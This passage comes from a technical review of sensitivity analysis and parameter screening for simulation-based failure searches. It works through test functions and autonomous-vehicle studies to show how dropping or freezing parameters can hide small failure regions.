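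This is good evidence that about a thousand runs are enough to cut nearly a hundred inputs to fewer than thirty and still describe the hottest tenth of the runs. But both studies defined "critical" as the hottest tenth, which guaranteed about 89 critical runs in one and 100 in the other. A tester who defines it by a fixed safety requirement may have no critical runs to analyze.

Marrel and colleagues also tried a test function with 20 inputs. Using 200 runs, HSIC correctly kept an input that has no effect on the average output by itself but interacts strongly with another. They warn, however, that the tests could miss an input that has little influence overall but matters a great deal in combination with a scenario input, especially if the sample is small. They leave detecting such errors to future work.

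### Indices computed from failures

A tester who has a sample of failures can also estimate the Sobol indices of the failure indicator from it, without further runs. By Bayes' rule, the chance of failure at a given value of xᵢ is p·f(xᵢ | F)/f(xᵢ), where f(xᵢ) is the parameter's overall density and f(xᵢ | F) its density among failures. The first-order index is therefore

Sᵢ = p/(1 − p) × Var[f(xᵢ | F)/f(xᵢ)].

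In the pocket example, the ratio of densities is 20 inside the interval and 0 outside, so its variance is 19 and the formula gives the 0.0024 found earlier.

*Variance-based reliability sensitivity with dependent inputs using failure samples* (Ehre, Papaioannou and Straub, 2023) extends this approach to dependent parameters. A first-order index requires the density of only one parameter among the failures, which is easy to estimate. A total index requires the joint density of all the other parameters, and that estimate quickly becomes less accurate as parameters are added, with significant errors already at four inputs.

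Unfortunately, when failures are rare, the first-order indices can be close to zero for parameters that matter, as in the pocket example.

Shapley effects are a compromise. The tester adds parameters to a group one at a time and records how much each one increases the share of the indicator's variance that the group explains. A parameter's Shapley effect is the average increase it produces over all possible orders. The effects add up to 1 and divide interactions among the parameters involved. In the two-by-two tide example, the obstacle and the tide each have a Shapley effect of one half, although their first-order indices and HSICs are all zero.

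*High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (Monteiro, Morio and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating these effects in larger problems from a single sample of failures. The method uses half of the sample to estimate the density of each group of parameters among failures, and the other half to average the resulting ratio of densities. Thirty parameters can be added to the group in about 10³² orders, so the method averages over 100 random orders.

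| Test case | Inputs studied | Failure probability | Failures in the sample | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nonlinear function (Ehre and colleagues) | 3 | 0.0053 | 10,000 | First-order indices accurate, total indices less so |
| Short column under load (Ehre and colleagues) | 4 | 0.0093 | At least 10,000 | Total indices scattered widely |
| Wind turbine foundation (Ehre and colleagues) | 5 | – | 10,000 or 30,000 | First-order indices only |
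| Weighted sum (Monteiro and colleagues) | 30 | About 0.001 | 5,000 | Shapley effects mostly close to the reference values |
| Forest fire model (Monteiro and colleagues) | 10 | About 0.0001 | 5,400 | Shapley effects missed the reference values |

In the forest fire model, three density estimators agreed with one another but not with the reference values, so agreement between methods does not show that the estimates are right. Monteiro and colleagues' error bounds do not cover this bias either. The foundation model had another 82 inputs, which describe how soil strength varies with depth. Ehre and colleagues left them out because earlier analyses had found their effect negligible, and they note that an 82-dimensional density estimate would not be reliable anyway.

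### The need for failures already in hand

All these measures of influence on failure require a sample that contains failures. If no run has failed, the indicator is zero for every run, and every parameter appears to have no influence. In the pocket example, 1,000 random runs produce no failures 88 percent of the time.

A few failures can be enough to justify keeping an input. If the values of x₁ in three random failures all lie within a span of 5 percent of its range, the tester has good reason to keep x₁, because three independent uniform values would be that close together less than 1 percent of the time. But finding three failures from the pocket takes about 24,000 random runs on average, and finding the 5,000 failures of the 30-input test would take about five million.

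To collect failures, the tester has to search the full parameter space, which is the search that screening was supposed to shorten. Screening can still reduce the work of mapping the borders of the failure regions found.

As with junta testing, the result also depends on which regions the failures come from. Suppose the system with the pocket has a fifth parameter and also fails whenever x₅ is below 0.02. A thousand random runs then contain about 20 failures, which is plenty for an independence test on x₅. But 88 percent of the time, none of those failures comes from the pocket, so the tester sees no reason to keep x₁, x₂ or x₃.

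The pocket now makes up only 0.6 percent of the failure volume, and the total index of x₁ for the failure indicator falls from 0.95 to 0.006. Even with exact indices, a cut-off of 0.01 would drop x₁, x₂ and x₃. Measures of influence on failure are weighted by volume, so a large known failure region can hide a small one, just as x₄ hid the pocket when the tester screened on the score.

The tester can exclude the known region and repeat the screening on the remaining scenarios, where the total index of x₁ is again 0.95. However, those scenarios may contain no known failures from which to estimate the index.

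### Relaxing the threshold

When failures are scarce, analysts commonly count near-failures too. Raguet and Marrel do this gradually, weighting each run by exp(−D/s), where D is the distance of its score from the critical range and s is a scale the analyst chooses. If the requirement is a clearance of 5 metres and s is 10 metres, a run with a clearance of 6 metres gets a weight of 0.90, one with 15 metres gets 0.37, and one with 55 metres gets 0.007. They note that this assumes some regularity, since near-failures must carry similar information to failures.

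Spagnol and colleagues included the design of a welded beam with four parameters among their optimisation tests. Only 0.056 percent of designs met all the constraints, or about 28 in a sample of 50,000, so they loosened the constraints until at least 100 did. Screening then dropped two parameters, which were fixed at their values in the best design sampled. This cut a local search from 500 evaluations to about 50, but the search ended at a cost of 1.97, compared with the best known cost of 1.72. A designer may accept a cost 14 percent higher in exchange for a faster search, but if "failure" meant a cost below 1.9, the search with fixed parameters would have found none.

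A threshold that is too loose can also hide a parameter's influence entirely. Spagnol and colleagues give an example with two parameters between −5 and 5. The score is |x₁| when |x₁| is above 2.3, and |x₂ − 2| − 6 otherwise. Suppose failure means a score below −5, which happens in about 9 percent of scenarios and requires x₂ to be between 1 and 3. If the tester relaxes the threshold to 3, only x₁ decides whether a run counts as critical, so x₂ has zero measured influence. If the tester then freezes x₂ at 0, the score never falls below −4 and the search finds no failures. A threshold that selected only the lowest tenth of scores would have shown that both parameters matter.

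### Approaching failure in steps

Rare-event sampling tightens the threshold in steps instead of using a single loose one. In subset simulation, one version of this, the tester makes 1,000 random runs and keeps the 100 with the lowest scores. The tester then makes small random changes to these to produce 1,000 new scenarios, all with scores no higher than the highest of the 100. The tester again keeps the lowest tenth, and repeats until many runs fail. Ehre and colleagues used subset simulation and a related method to get 10,000 failures of their three-input function from about 40,000 runs. Plain sampling would have taken almost two million.

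Whether this works for a hidden region depends on the scores around it. Consider a second system with the same pocket of failures but a different score:

g = the largest of |x₁ − 0.425|, |x₂ − 0.425| and |x₃ − 0.425|,

with failure when g is below 0.025. The two systems fail in the same scenarios (except on the border of the pocket), but the second score falls steadily as the scenario approaches the pocket.

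| | Original score, flat around the pocket | Graded score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest tenth of 1,000 random runs | x₄ below about 0.1, the others anywhere | x₁, x₂ and x₃ all within about 0.23 of the centre of the pocket |
| Parameters that these runs suggest keeping | x₄ | x₁, x₂ and x₃ |
| Result of four batches of 1,000 runs | At most a 39 percent chance of hitting the pocket | About 125 failures in the fourth batch |

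Relaxing the threshold identifies the right parameters from the first batch when the score is graded. With the original score, successive batches move towards x₄ = 0 but the other three parameters remain scattered, so the chance of finding the pocket is no better than with 4,000 random runs. Spagnol and colleagues likewise expect their method to work on functions without a "needle in the haystack".

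Even when following the score does lead the search to failures, the ranking of the parameters may change during the search. Monteiro and colleagues computed Shapley effects at each step of a rare-event search with 20 inputs and a failure probability of about 10⁻⁵, using the 3,000 most extreme of 10,000 runs per step. The input x₁₃ had a major influence at first but none by the last steps, while the joint influence of x₃ and x₄ grew.

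The formula suggests why. Its output contains the terms 5x₁₃ and 5x₃x₄, and failure means an output above 100. At four standard deviations from the mean, x₁₃ adds 20 to the output, while x₃ and x₄ together can add 80. A tester who screened at a mild threshold could therefore underrate x₃ and x₄. Monteiro and colleagues caution that each ranking describes only the move from one threshold to the next, so relying on the last step alone is also risky. It is safer to keep every parameter free until the search reaches actual failures.

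A vehicle's clearance may shrink steadily as an obstacle moves towards its route, in which case relaxed thresholds lead towards the collision. An abrupt change of route, as in Mullins's tests, may occur without this steady decrease. The tester can check whether the score declines gradually around known failures, but it may not do so around undiscovered ones.

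## Experiments on test functions with known answers

Nobody knows how many failure regions a search of a real simulator has missed. With a mathematical test function, researchers can calculate the border of every failure region and the influence of every parameter from the formula. They can therefore measure what a search finds, and what it no longer finds when it gives some parameters less weight or fixes their values.

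### RAPT's nearest-neighbour search

Mullins, who worked on RAPT at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, first tried RAPT's search on functions with known borders. One of them, Plates 2D, takes two inputs and returns one of five categories, each representing a kind of mission outcome. Plates 3D does the same with three inputs.

For each new batch, the search draws many random candidate scenarios and simulates those with the highest ratings. The rating described earlier has the formula

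rating = V^α × L^β,

where V is the variance of the scores of the candidate's nearest neighbours, L is their average distance from it, and the exponents α and β set the balance between following borders and exploring.

When the results are categories, V is the share of neighbour pairs whose results differ. If three of five neighbours pass and two fail, six of the ten pairs differ and V is 0.6. If all five pass, V is zero and so is the rating, however far away the neighbours are. With pass/fail results, the search therefore explores untouched areas only in its first random batch, or when too few candidates remain near known borders to fill a batch. Something like the second case happened on Plates 2D, where runs began to spread over the rest of the space once the search had covered all the borders.

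Mullins measured precision, which reflects how many runs land near a border, and coverage, the share of the borders with runs nearby. On Plates 2D, the nearest-neighbour search converged in under 1,000 runs. On Plates 3D, it needed more than 10,000 to cover 90 percent of the borders, and the other methods reached about half that coverage. Adding one parameter that mattered thus raised the number of runs needed about tenfold.

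### Adding inputs that do nothing

An inert parameter also makes the search harder, because it changes which scenarios count as neighbours. According to *A survey on high-dimensional Gaussian process modeling with application to Bayesian optimization*, the average squared distance between two random points in a d-dimensional unit cube is about d/6. With three relevant inputs and ten inert ones, the relevant inputs contribute only 3/13 of that, or 23 percent. Adding the inert inputs also moves neighbours much farther away. Among 10,000 random runs, the nearest to a given point is typically about 0.03 away in three dimensions, but more than 0.5 away in 13. At that larger distance, a run gives little information about where a border lies.

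Sensitivity scaling corrects the distances by weighting each parameter by its importance. The search estimates importance by fitting a classification tree after each batch. The tree splits the runs on one parameter at a time until each group contains mostly one result, and a parameter's importance reflects how much its splits help to separate the results. This works even if the importance of an inert input is not exactly zero. If the three relevant inputs have weights of 1 and the ten inert ones have weights of 0.05, the inert inputs contribute less than 1 percent of the average squared distance.

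Mullins tested this by adding between 0 and 10 inert inputs to Plates 3D and giving each search 10,000 runs. Without scaling, precision fell by about 90 percent, and the search soon did no better than a Sobol sequence, which spreads runs evenly regardless of earlier results. With scaling, precision fell by about 15 percent.

This is good evidence that scaling removes most of the harm useless parameters do to a search, but it doesn't show how much harm comes from giving less weight to a useful one, because a search can ignore an inert parameter without missing anything.

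In a second test, every input mattered, but for different outputs. Mullins combined four two-input functions into one system with eight inputs and four outputs, and searched for the borders of one, two, three or all four outputs at once. The unscaled search got much worse as outputs were added. The scaled search got somewhat worse but still beat the evenly spread runs.

The scaled search fits a separate tree for each output, rates every candidate once with each tree's weights, and averages the ratings. An input that matters for only one output therefore keeps its full weight in that output's rating. A tester who uses a single combined ranking could drop a parameter that determines whether the system meets one requirement, because that parameter doesn't affect the other three.

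### Freezing parameters of the G-function

Wang and colleagues measured the harm done by freezing. Their test case was the 21-parameter g-function mentioned earlier, a product of factors (|4xᵢ − 2| + aᵢ) / (1 + aᵢ), with these values of a:

| Influence | Number of parameters | Values of a |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong | 4 | 0 to 0.09 |
| Moderate | 7 | 2 to 3.15 |
| Weak | 4 | 8 to 16 |
| Negligible | 6 | 70 to 99 |

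They ran the full function and the reduced one on the same scenarios and compared the outputs in three ways:

- **relative mean absolute error**, the average absolute difference divided by the average output of the full function
- **correlation** between the two sets of outputs
- **relative variance**, the variance of the reduced function's outputs divided by that of the full function's

Wang and colleagues froze the parameters in groups. They resampled the Morris elementary effects to see which ranks were uncertain, and grouped parameters whose ranks overlapped. After 40 trajectories there were three groups, of six, four and eleven parameters. Freezing the first six at 0.25 gave a mean absolute error of at most 1.83 percent (the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval). Freezing the next four as well raised that upper end to 7.83 percent, above their limit of 5 percent.

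After 80 trajectories, the method could separate three of those four parameters from the fourth. Freezing nine parameters then gave an error of roughly 4.5 to 6 percent, still too uncertain to meet the limit. Wang and colleagues raised the limit to 6 percent so that all nine could be frozen, and justified this as a practical trade-off between accuracy and further computation. That may be sensible for a forecast, but a tester who loosens the limit after seeing the errors can hardly cite it later to support a claim of completeness.

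The three measures can give very different results. With twelve parameters frozen, the correlation had changed by less than 6 percent, but the mean absolute error was nearly 20 percent. Correlation is unaffected by a constant factor, so a reduced simulation that returned twice the right clearance in every scenario would have a correlation of 1, even though it would report many collisions as safe passes.

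The most surprising errors came from the choice of frozen value. As an earlier section reported, freezing only the six negligible parameters could cause an error of up to 7.4 percent. Each factor is exactly 1 at xᵢ = 0.25, so freezing a parameter there leaves the average output unchanged. At xᵢ = 0 the factor is 1 + 1/(1 + aᵢ), which is 1.4 percent too high for a = 70 and 1 percent too high for a = 99. All six factors are too high at xᵢ = 0, and their product is 1.074, which gives the 7.4 percent error.

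The total index of the six parameters as a group is only about 0.0004. If the frozen values are chosen at random, the freezing theorem gives an average squared error, as a share of the variance, of twice the index. Freezing all six at 0 gives an error of about 20 times the index, and freezing them all at the midpoint gives about 18 times. For k equally weak parameters of this kind, the error at the worst frozen values is about 1 + 3k times the group's index, so the factor is 4 for one parameter, as before, and 49 for 16.

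However, the G-function is an easy model of failure if the system fails when the output is low. Each factor in the product falls steadily as its parameter approaches the middle of its range, so moving from any failing scenario straight towards the centre of the box never raises the output. The failing scenarios therefore form a single region. This region crosses every slice made by fixing the weak parameters, because the output is zero whenever x₁ is 0.5. Freezing those parameters moves the region's border a little but cannot hide the region.

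### Split-and-Doubt

A tester can also revise the selection of parameters during the search. *Sequential dimension reduction for learning features of expensive black-box functions* (2019) criticises screening before the search as inflexible, because the selection is then fixed. Its alternative, Split-and-Doubt, re-evaluates the selection before every new run. Ben Salem, Bachoc and colleagues published the method in a journal in *Gaussian Process-Based Dimension Reduction for Goal-Oriented Sequential Design* (2019).

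The method fits a Gaussian process, which has a correlation length for each parameter. If two scenarios differ by h in one parameter only, a common choice makes the correlation between their scores

exp(−h² / (2ℓ²)),

where ℓ is that parameter's correlation length. With ℓ = 0.2, the scores at the two ends of the range are practically unrelated. With ℓ = 5, their correlation is 0.98, so the model predicts almost the same score at both ends.

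Ben Salem (2018), in *Split, doubt and design in high dimension with general surrogates*, describes one round as follows:

1. **Split.** Sort the parameters into a major group, with short correlation lengths, and a minor group, with long ones.
2. **Search.** Choose values for the major parameters that serve the goal, such as finding the best score or estimating a probability of failure.
3. **Doubt.** Look for a challenger, a different set of correlation lengths that would explain the existing runs almost as well but casts doubt on the split.
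4. **Test the doubt.** Choose values for the minor parameters at which the original model and the challenger make clearly different predictions.
5. **Run** the scenario made up of these major and minor values, and refit the model.

A single run both advances the search and tests the selection, so the doubt step needs no extra runs. The minor parameters also keep changing throughout, so no parameter is permanently fixed.

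The preprint gives the split some theoretical support by proving that large correlation lengths correspond to inactive parameters. *A survey on high-dimensional Gaussian process modeling with application to Bayesian optimization* notes that this holds asymptotically, but adds that a parameter with a longer correlation length than another is not necessarily less important. For example, a score that rises steeply in a straight line as a parameter increases is very smooth, so a model may give that parameter a long correlation length even though it matters a great deal.

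Ben Salem's numerical test used the Ackley function, a standard optimisation problem with many local minima. It had six active inputs, to which Ben Salem added 14 inert ones. Four algorithms looked for the minimum from ten different initial designs, with about 35 further runs each:

- EGO, a standard search that uses all 20 inputs and picks the run with the largest expected improvement
- Split-and-Doubt with EGO choosing the major values
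- the same method without the doubt, which gives the minor inputs random values
- Split-and-Doubt with UP-EGO, which judges the model's uncertainty by refitting it with one run left out at a time

Ben Salem concludes that Split-and-Doubt is efficient, especially with UP-EGO. The version without doubt is a good comparison because it separates the benefit of testing the selection from the benefit of concentrating on a few inputs.

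In a failure search, the doubt step should be most useful when a small sample has made an influential parameter look weak. In the example from the section on the Morris method, four unlucky trajectories put the obstacle below the depth in the ranking. A challenger with a shorter correlation length for the obstacle would fit so few runs almost as well as the current model, and the doubt step would choose a run to distinguish between the two.

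This method helps much less with the pocket of failures described earlier. Until a run lands in the pocket, the scores depend on x₄ alone. The chance of having found the pocket is again at most m/8,000, which is about 0.4 percent after 35 runs.

### Dropout

Li, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *High Dimensional Bayesian Optimization Using Dropout*, go further and do not rank the parameters at all. Bayesian optimisation looks for the highest score by fitting a Gaussian process to the runs so far and choosing the next run where the predicted score, the uncertainty, or both are high. With many parameters, even choosing the next run becomes a hard optimisation problem. In the dropout version, the search picks k of the d parameters at random before each run, optimises only those, and fills in the others in one of three ways:

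- **Random:** draw the remaining values at random.
- **Copy:** take them from the best scenario so far.
- **Mix:** draw them at random with a small probability, and otherwise copy them.

Copying may trap the search near a local optimum, while mixing gives it a chance to escape. Li and colleagues saw this on a function with two peaks, one twice as high as the other. With two or five parameters and the peaks far apart, copying did poorly, while random filling and mixing worked. With 20 parameters and the peaks closer together, copying was slightly better on average. The first result matters more when searching for separate failure regions, because a second peak resembles a second region.

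They also prove a bound on the average regret, which is the difference between the best possible score and the scores of the runs. In the long run it is at most

2L(d − k),

where L limits how steeply the score can change with any one parameter. The authors accept this remaining gap as the price of dropping parameters. However, the bound is often too loose to be informative. If every parameter runs from 0 to 1, no two scores can differ by more than Ld, so the bound adds nothing unless k is more than half of d. In none of the paper's experiments was it more than half.

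The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem. Li and colleagues compared the methods on the two-peak function and on a function whose parameters interact, with 500 runs per search and 20 repetitions. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation did best with 5 or 10 parameters, but the copying and mixing versions of dropout did clearly better with 20 or 30. They also did better on an aluminium alloy design with 13 parameters, where mixing raised the simulated utility from about 4.5 to 5.1 in 500 iterations, while ordinary Bayesian optimisation stayed at around 4.8 after the first 100 iterations.

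Li and colleagues may have handicapped the ordinary search by fixing the correlation length at 0.1 for every parameter. If 500 runs are scattered over a box with sides of length 1, the correlation between a new scenario and its nearest run is about 0.1 in five dimensions but less than 10⁻¹⁶ in 20. In 20 dimensions, earlier runs therefore have practically no effect on the model's predictions except right next to those runs. Dropout avoids this problem by fitting its model to only five parameters at a time. Some of its advantage might disappear if the ordinary search used longer correlation lengths.

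### Whether the search still needs a selection

Binois's 2024 slides, *Options for high-dimensional Bayesian optimization*, still list screening among the main ways to handle many parameters. They also cite new arguments that standard Bayesian optimization works well once its settings suit the number of parameters, including a 2024 paper titled *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimension*. The proposed changes include better prior assumptions about correlation lengths and a different correlation function. Binois suggests that these results may also be a hint that more complex structure is even harder to learn.

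Other researchers still reduce the parameters first. In the conference talk *Active Subspace Embedding for Parsimonious Gaussian Process Surrogates*, Marrel and Iooss (2026) consider simulators with 10 to 100 inputs and a fixed sample of 100 to 1,000 runs. They report that a Gaussian process with that many inputs becomes slower to fit, less accurate and numerically unstable. They screen the inputs with HSIC tests, then replace the remaining ones with an active subspace, a few weighted sums of the inputs along which the output varies most.

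The two positions are compatible because the goals differ. An optimiser needs a model that leads it to one good scenario, even if the model is poor everywhere else. Marrel and Iooss need a model that predicts well over the whole space. Boundary mapping is closer to the second task, since the model has to be right along every border. Successful optimisation with all the parameters therefore does not show that boundary mapping can work without screening.

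### Parameters that matter only in places

The test functions differ in what they ask of a selection method:

| Test | Parameters that matter | Other parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mullins, Plates 3D | 3 | 0 to 10, all inert |
| Wang and colleagues, G-function | 21, from strong to negligible | None |
| Ben Salem, Ackley function | 6 | 14, all inert |
| Li and colleagues, two functions | 5, 10, 20 or 30 | None |

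None of the test functions has a parameter that matters only in a small region. The weak parameters of the G-function come closest to a hard case, but each changes the output by the same percentage everywhere. A few hundred runs are enough to recognise such a parameter, because every run is equally informative about it.

*Sequential Optimization in Locally Important Dimensions* (Winkel, Stallings and colleagues, 2019) studies a function of two inputs that reaches its maximum in two separate areas. Only x₁ matters in one area, and only x₂ matters in the other.

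SOLID first removes parameters that seem to have no effect anywhere. It adds one or more random inputs to the design and can use their estimated probability of being active as the cut-off. For each remaining parameter, it then predicts the scores near the best scenario found so far, once with the fitted model and once with that parameter's effect switched off. If the two sets of predictions are highly correlated, SOLID treats the parameter as locally inactive and concentrates the search on the others. On three test functions and a set of robot data, SOLID found better scores in the first few runs than standard methods, which needed more runs to reach comparable scores.

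SOLID uses local differences to drop more parameters, whereas a failure search would need to use them to keep some. In the two-input example, suppose that the maximum stands for failure and that the search finds the area where only x₁ matters. A tester who then froze x₂ because it has no effect there would miss the other area, unless the frozen value happened to lie inside it. SOLID sets locally inactive parameters aside only temporarily, but it removes globally inactive ones permanently. A parameter that matters only in a small region would look globally inactive if no runs fell in that region.

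Both areas in this example are also large enough to see on a plot of the whole function. The five-parameter system from the previous section would be a harder test. It fails whenever x₅ is below 0.02, and also in a pocket where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are all between 0.40 and 0.45. Mullins's work includes no result for RAPT's scaled search on such a system, but the rules of the search make the outcome roughly predictable.

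The first batches would contain failures with low x₅ and probably none from the pocket. The classification tree would give x₅ nearly all the importance, and the search would concentrate its runs around x₅ = 0.02. The candidates would still have random values of x₁, x₂ and x₃, so each run would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of having all three in the pocket's range. Over 10,000 runs, the chance of at least one such run is about 71 percent. The chance of discovering the pocket is lower, because a run with x₅ below 0.02 would fail whether or not it was in the pocket. Freezing x₁, x₂ and x₃ at 0.5 would reduce the chance to zero, so scaling is safer than freezing.

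Even if one run fails in the pocket, the search might not find more failures there. Suppose that run has x₅ = 0.6. A single failure among 10,000 runs would give x₁, x₂ and x₃ less than 1 percent of the importance of x₅, so the search would still measure distance almost entirely along x₅. It would send more runs near x₅ = 0.6, because one run failed there while others passed, but it would again choose the other parameters at random. Each new run would have the same 1 in 8,000 chance of landing in the pocket. A tester who reads through the failing runs would notice that this one differs from the rest, and could find its causes by redrawing one parameter at a time.

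## Simulation studies of autonomous and automated vehicles

Real control software has no such formula, so researchers who screen the parameters of vehicle tests judge the result indirectly. They measure how close together the passing and failing scenarios lie, how well the remaining parameters predict failures, or how many dangerous scenarios a search finds. A search over a reduced set of parameters can miss an entire failure region even if the set does well on all three measures.

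### RAPT's underwater vehicle

For the 18-parameter underwater mission, Mullins compared RAPT's scaled search with an evenly spread Sobol sequence, submitting a million scenarios for each. Some scenarios were invalid, for example because an obstacle lay on top of the recovery point. Without them, 883,000 runs remained for the scaled search and 850,000 for the even sample. Each run fell into one of four classes:

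| | All mission objectives met | Some mission objectives missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All safety rules kept | Total success | Safety success |
| Some safety rules broken | Mission success | Total failure |

Four classes can meet at six kinds of border, and for each kind Mullins measured the distance between pairs of runs on opposite sides. The pairs from the scaled search were 4 to 8 percent closer together than those from the even sample. The scaled search also put 20 percent fewer runs on the most common border, between safety success and total failure, and at least 50 percent more on the others.

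Two runs separated by a small distance can still differ greatly. By Mullins's conversion, a distance of 0.01 can mean a 27-minute shift in start time, or a 457-metre shift in the position of a minor obstacle whose sides are only 50 metres long.

The positions of the three minor obstacles were among the weak parameters. One likely reason is that most possible positions are far from the vehicle's route. The sonar reaches 100 metres and the operating area is 3 kilometres wide, so on a straight run across it the vehicle can detect an obstacle in only about 7 percent of the obstacle's possible positions. But hitting a minor obstacle is a safety failure and ends the run. A tester who fixed all three in a corner away from the route because of their low rank would never see such a collision, or any fault in how the software avoids minor obstacles.

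The weights also affect how engineers interpret the results. RAPT uses them again when it pairs runs across a border, so two runs in a pair can have quite different obstacle positions. For one pair, Mullins checked the vehicle's path and ruled out these differences because the vehicle had not interacted with the minor obstacles. Mullins traced the outcome to the transmission window. With a shorter window, the vehicle left for the transmission area earlier and used less fuel trying to pass the barriers. It could then complete the mission, but the barriers and the no-go region trapped it, and it had to cross the no-go region to get home. An engineer who relied on the weights alone could overlook a low-weight parameter that changed the outcome.

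Mullins could not measure coverage here in the same way as on the test functions. The even sample gives some assurance, because it varies all 18 parameters. If its runs are about as likely as random ones to land in a failure region, the sample had a 96 percent chance of placing at least one run in a region that covers half the range of every parameter. The chance was only 6 percent for a region that covers 40 percent of every range.

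Even a hit might not reveal a new region, because the four classes do not record which safety rule the vehicle broke. Mullins also deliberately made the software's decision-making suboptimal so that all four outcomes would occur more evenly. Failures of a finished product would probably be rarer and harder to find.

### Predicting failures from fewer features

Lankhorst, de Gelder and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Reduction for Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, observe that many researchers identify important scenario features, but few evaluate how dropping the others affects estimates of failure. They tried ten reduction techniques on three categories of road scenario, using data from earlier simulations that applied driver reference models (models of how a driver responds) to real-world driving data. They used machine-learning classifiers to predict failures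 from the full set of features and from reduced sets.

The measure of success was the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of predicted failures that are real, and recall is the share of real failures that the classifier predicts. A classifier that flags more scenarios as failures usually gains recall and loses precision. The area summarises this trade-off in one number, with 1 as the best value.

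The reduced feature sets predicted failures as well as the full set or better. Lankhorst and colleagues call the improvement significant, but in the master's thesis behind the paper, *Feature Reduction for Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles*, Lankhorst (2025) calls it marginal and says that a small fraction of the features was enough. Dropping features can improve predictions because a classifier with many inputs and limited data may learn accidental patterns.

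This is direct evidence that a few features can be enough to estimate failures, but much weaker evidence that the dropped features can be frozen, because they still varied in the simulations and were left out only of the classifier. Some of the ten techniques also combine several features into one, and a tester can't freeze a parameter that contributes to a combination the classifier still uses.

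Estimating failures also serves a different purpose from claiming completeness. De Gelder, one of the paper's co-authors, argues in *Safety assessment of automated vehicles using real-world driving scenarios* that searching for scenarios in which a system fails is not an effective way to prove that it is safe.

### Average accuracy and recall of regions

Suppose the system has m failure regions. Let wⱼ be the share of all failing scenarios that lie in region j, and rⱼ the share of those that the classifier recognises. Then

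ordinary recall = Σ wⱼrⱼ

region recall = (number of regions with rⱼ > 0) / m.

Losing region j entirely lowers ordinary recall by at most wⱼ, which can be tiny, but region recall counts every region equally, so losing one of two regions halves it.

In a hypothetical test set of 10,000 scenarios, 1,000 fail: 990 in a large region that depends on the car's speed, and 10 in a small region that also depends on the angle of a sensor. A classifier that does not use the sensor angle can recognise all 990 failures in the large region but cannot tell the other 10 from safe scenarios. Its precision is 100 percent, its ordinary recall is 99 percent and the area under its curve is about 0.99, but its region recall is only one half because it finds one of the two failure regions.

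A second classifier keeps the angle and detects failures in both regions, but it makes a few more mistakes overall and scores 0.97. Lankhorst and colleagues use this area to choose the best reduced set, which in this example would mean selecting the first classifier and dropping the angle.

The same problem affects instance-space analysis, which selects the features most closely related to test outcomes and uses them to draw a two-dimensional map of the tests. Neelofar and Aleti (2022), in *Identifying and Explaining Safety-critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles via Key Features*, applied it to 28,946 simulated scenarios for Baidu's Apollo driving software, 12,930 of them unsafe. They started with 61 features and discarded those that correlated only weakly with the outcome. Classifiers trained on the selected features predicted outcomes significantly better than classifiers trained on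 randomly chosen features.

Neelofar and Aleti also address completeness by drawing a boundary on the map around all the scenarios that are possible in practice and looking inside it for areas without tests. This can reveal gaps in a test suite, but only along the features that the map includes. If every test had the same value of a discarded feature, the map would not show it.

Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles*, used the method on a lane-keeping system. They selected 6,122 tests from a collection of more than 32,000, so that the car left its lane in half of them. Each test had 200 features, of which 19 described the road and 181 described what the car did. They reduced these in two steps:

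1. Keep features whose correlation with the outcome is at least 0.3, positive or negative. Sixteen remained.
2. Group similar features, and choose the combination of one from each group that best predicts the outcome. Ten remained, five about the road and five about the car.

Classifiers that used both road features and car features predicted outcomes better than classifiers that used only one kind. However, the tester cannot set the car features in advance. They include how much the steering varies, which is known only after the run, so a search can choose scenarios only by their road features.

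The correlation step can also discard a parameter that matters only in combination with another. In the two-by-two tide example, the obstacle and the tide each have exactly zero correlation with failure.

Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues scored the classifiers on 1,224 held-out tests, about 600 of which were failures. If a failure region accounts for one failure in 1,000, there is a 55 percent chance that none of those 600 comes from it. The scores would then be the same whether or not a classifier could recognise that region. The tests also came from three programs that search for difficult roads, so any region that all three missed is absent from both the training and test data.

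Using a sample in which half of the tests are failures also raises the precision. A classifier that catches 90 percent of failures and wrongly flags 10 percent of successes has a precision of 90 percent on such a sample. In the full collection, where about one test in ten fails, its precision would be about 50 percent.

### Searching after a sensitivity analysis

A tester can also judge a selection of parameters by how well a search performs with it. In *Taming Uncertainty in Critical Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems*, Grosse, Molin and colleagues (2025) use sensitivity analysis to help testers choose scenario parameters. They tried this in a highway case study with three search methods that differed in how strongly they concentrated on the most promising scenarios found so far.

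Grosse and colleagues found that reducing the uncertainty that the parameters introduce helped some of the methods find critical scenarios, while the input parameter values remained diverse. This is evidence that choosing parameters carefully can make a search more productive without confining it to near-copies of one scenario. But diverse values do not guarantee that the search reaches every region, because a hundred failures can have widely scattered speeds and distances and still belong to one large region.

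### Rankings that change with the traffic and the moment

The clearest evidence that parameter rankings are unstable comes from a study of BMW's Stochastic Cognitive Model, which simulates the human drivers that automated vehicles meet in safety tests. In *A Framework for Variance Based Sensitivity Analysis Applied to Stochastic Modelling*, Hefele (2023) estimated Sobol indices for 28 of the model's parameters in four traffic scenarios, with the driver's speed at a chosen moment as the output.

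| Traffic scenario | Moment | Parameters with influence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Empty road | 25 s | Desired speed, with an index of about 1 |
| Speed limit of 100 km/h | 25 s | Desired speed and willingness to exceed the limit |
| Stationary car ahead | 15 s | Desired speed, with an index of almost 1 |
| Stationary car ahead | 17 s | Also reaction time, queuing distance and braking rates, with strong interactions |

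A tester who screened on the empty road would drop the driver's reaction time. In the emergency-braking scenario, reaction time has little influence at 15 seconds, but at 17 seconds its total index is between 0.45 and 0.65, even though its first-order index is still almost zero.

Hefele's analysis of the speed limit scenario took 287,840 simulations for all 28 parameters. A second analysis kept only four parameters, doubled the number of samples and took 82,080 simulations. Hefele recommends first removing the negligible parameters using a small sample, then measuring the rest more precisely with a larger one. This is a sensible way to save computation within one scenario, but the table shows why the list of negligible parameters should not be reused for another.

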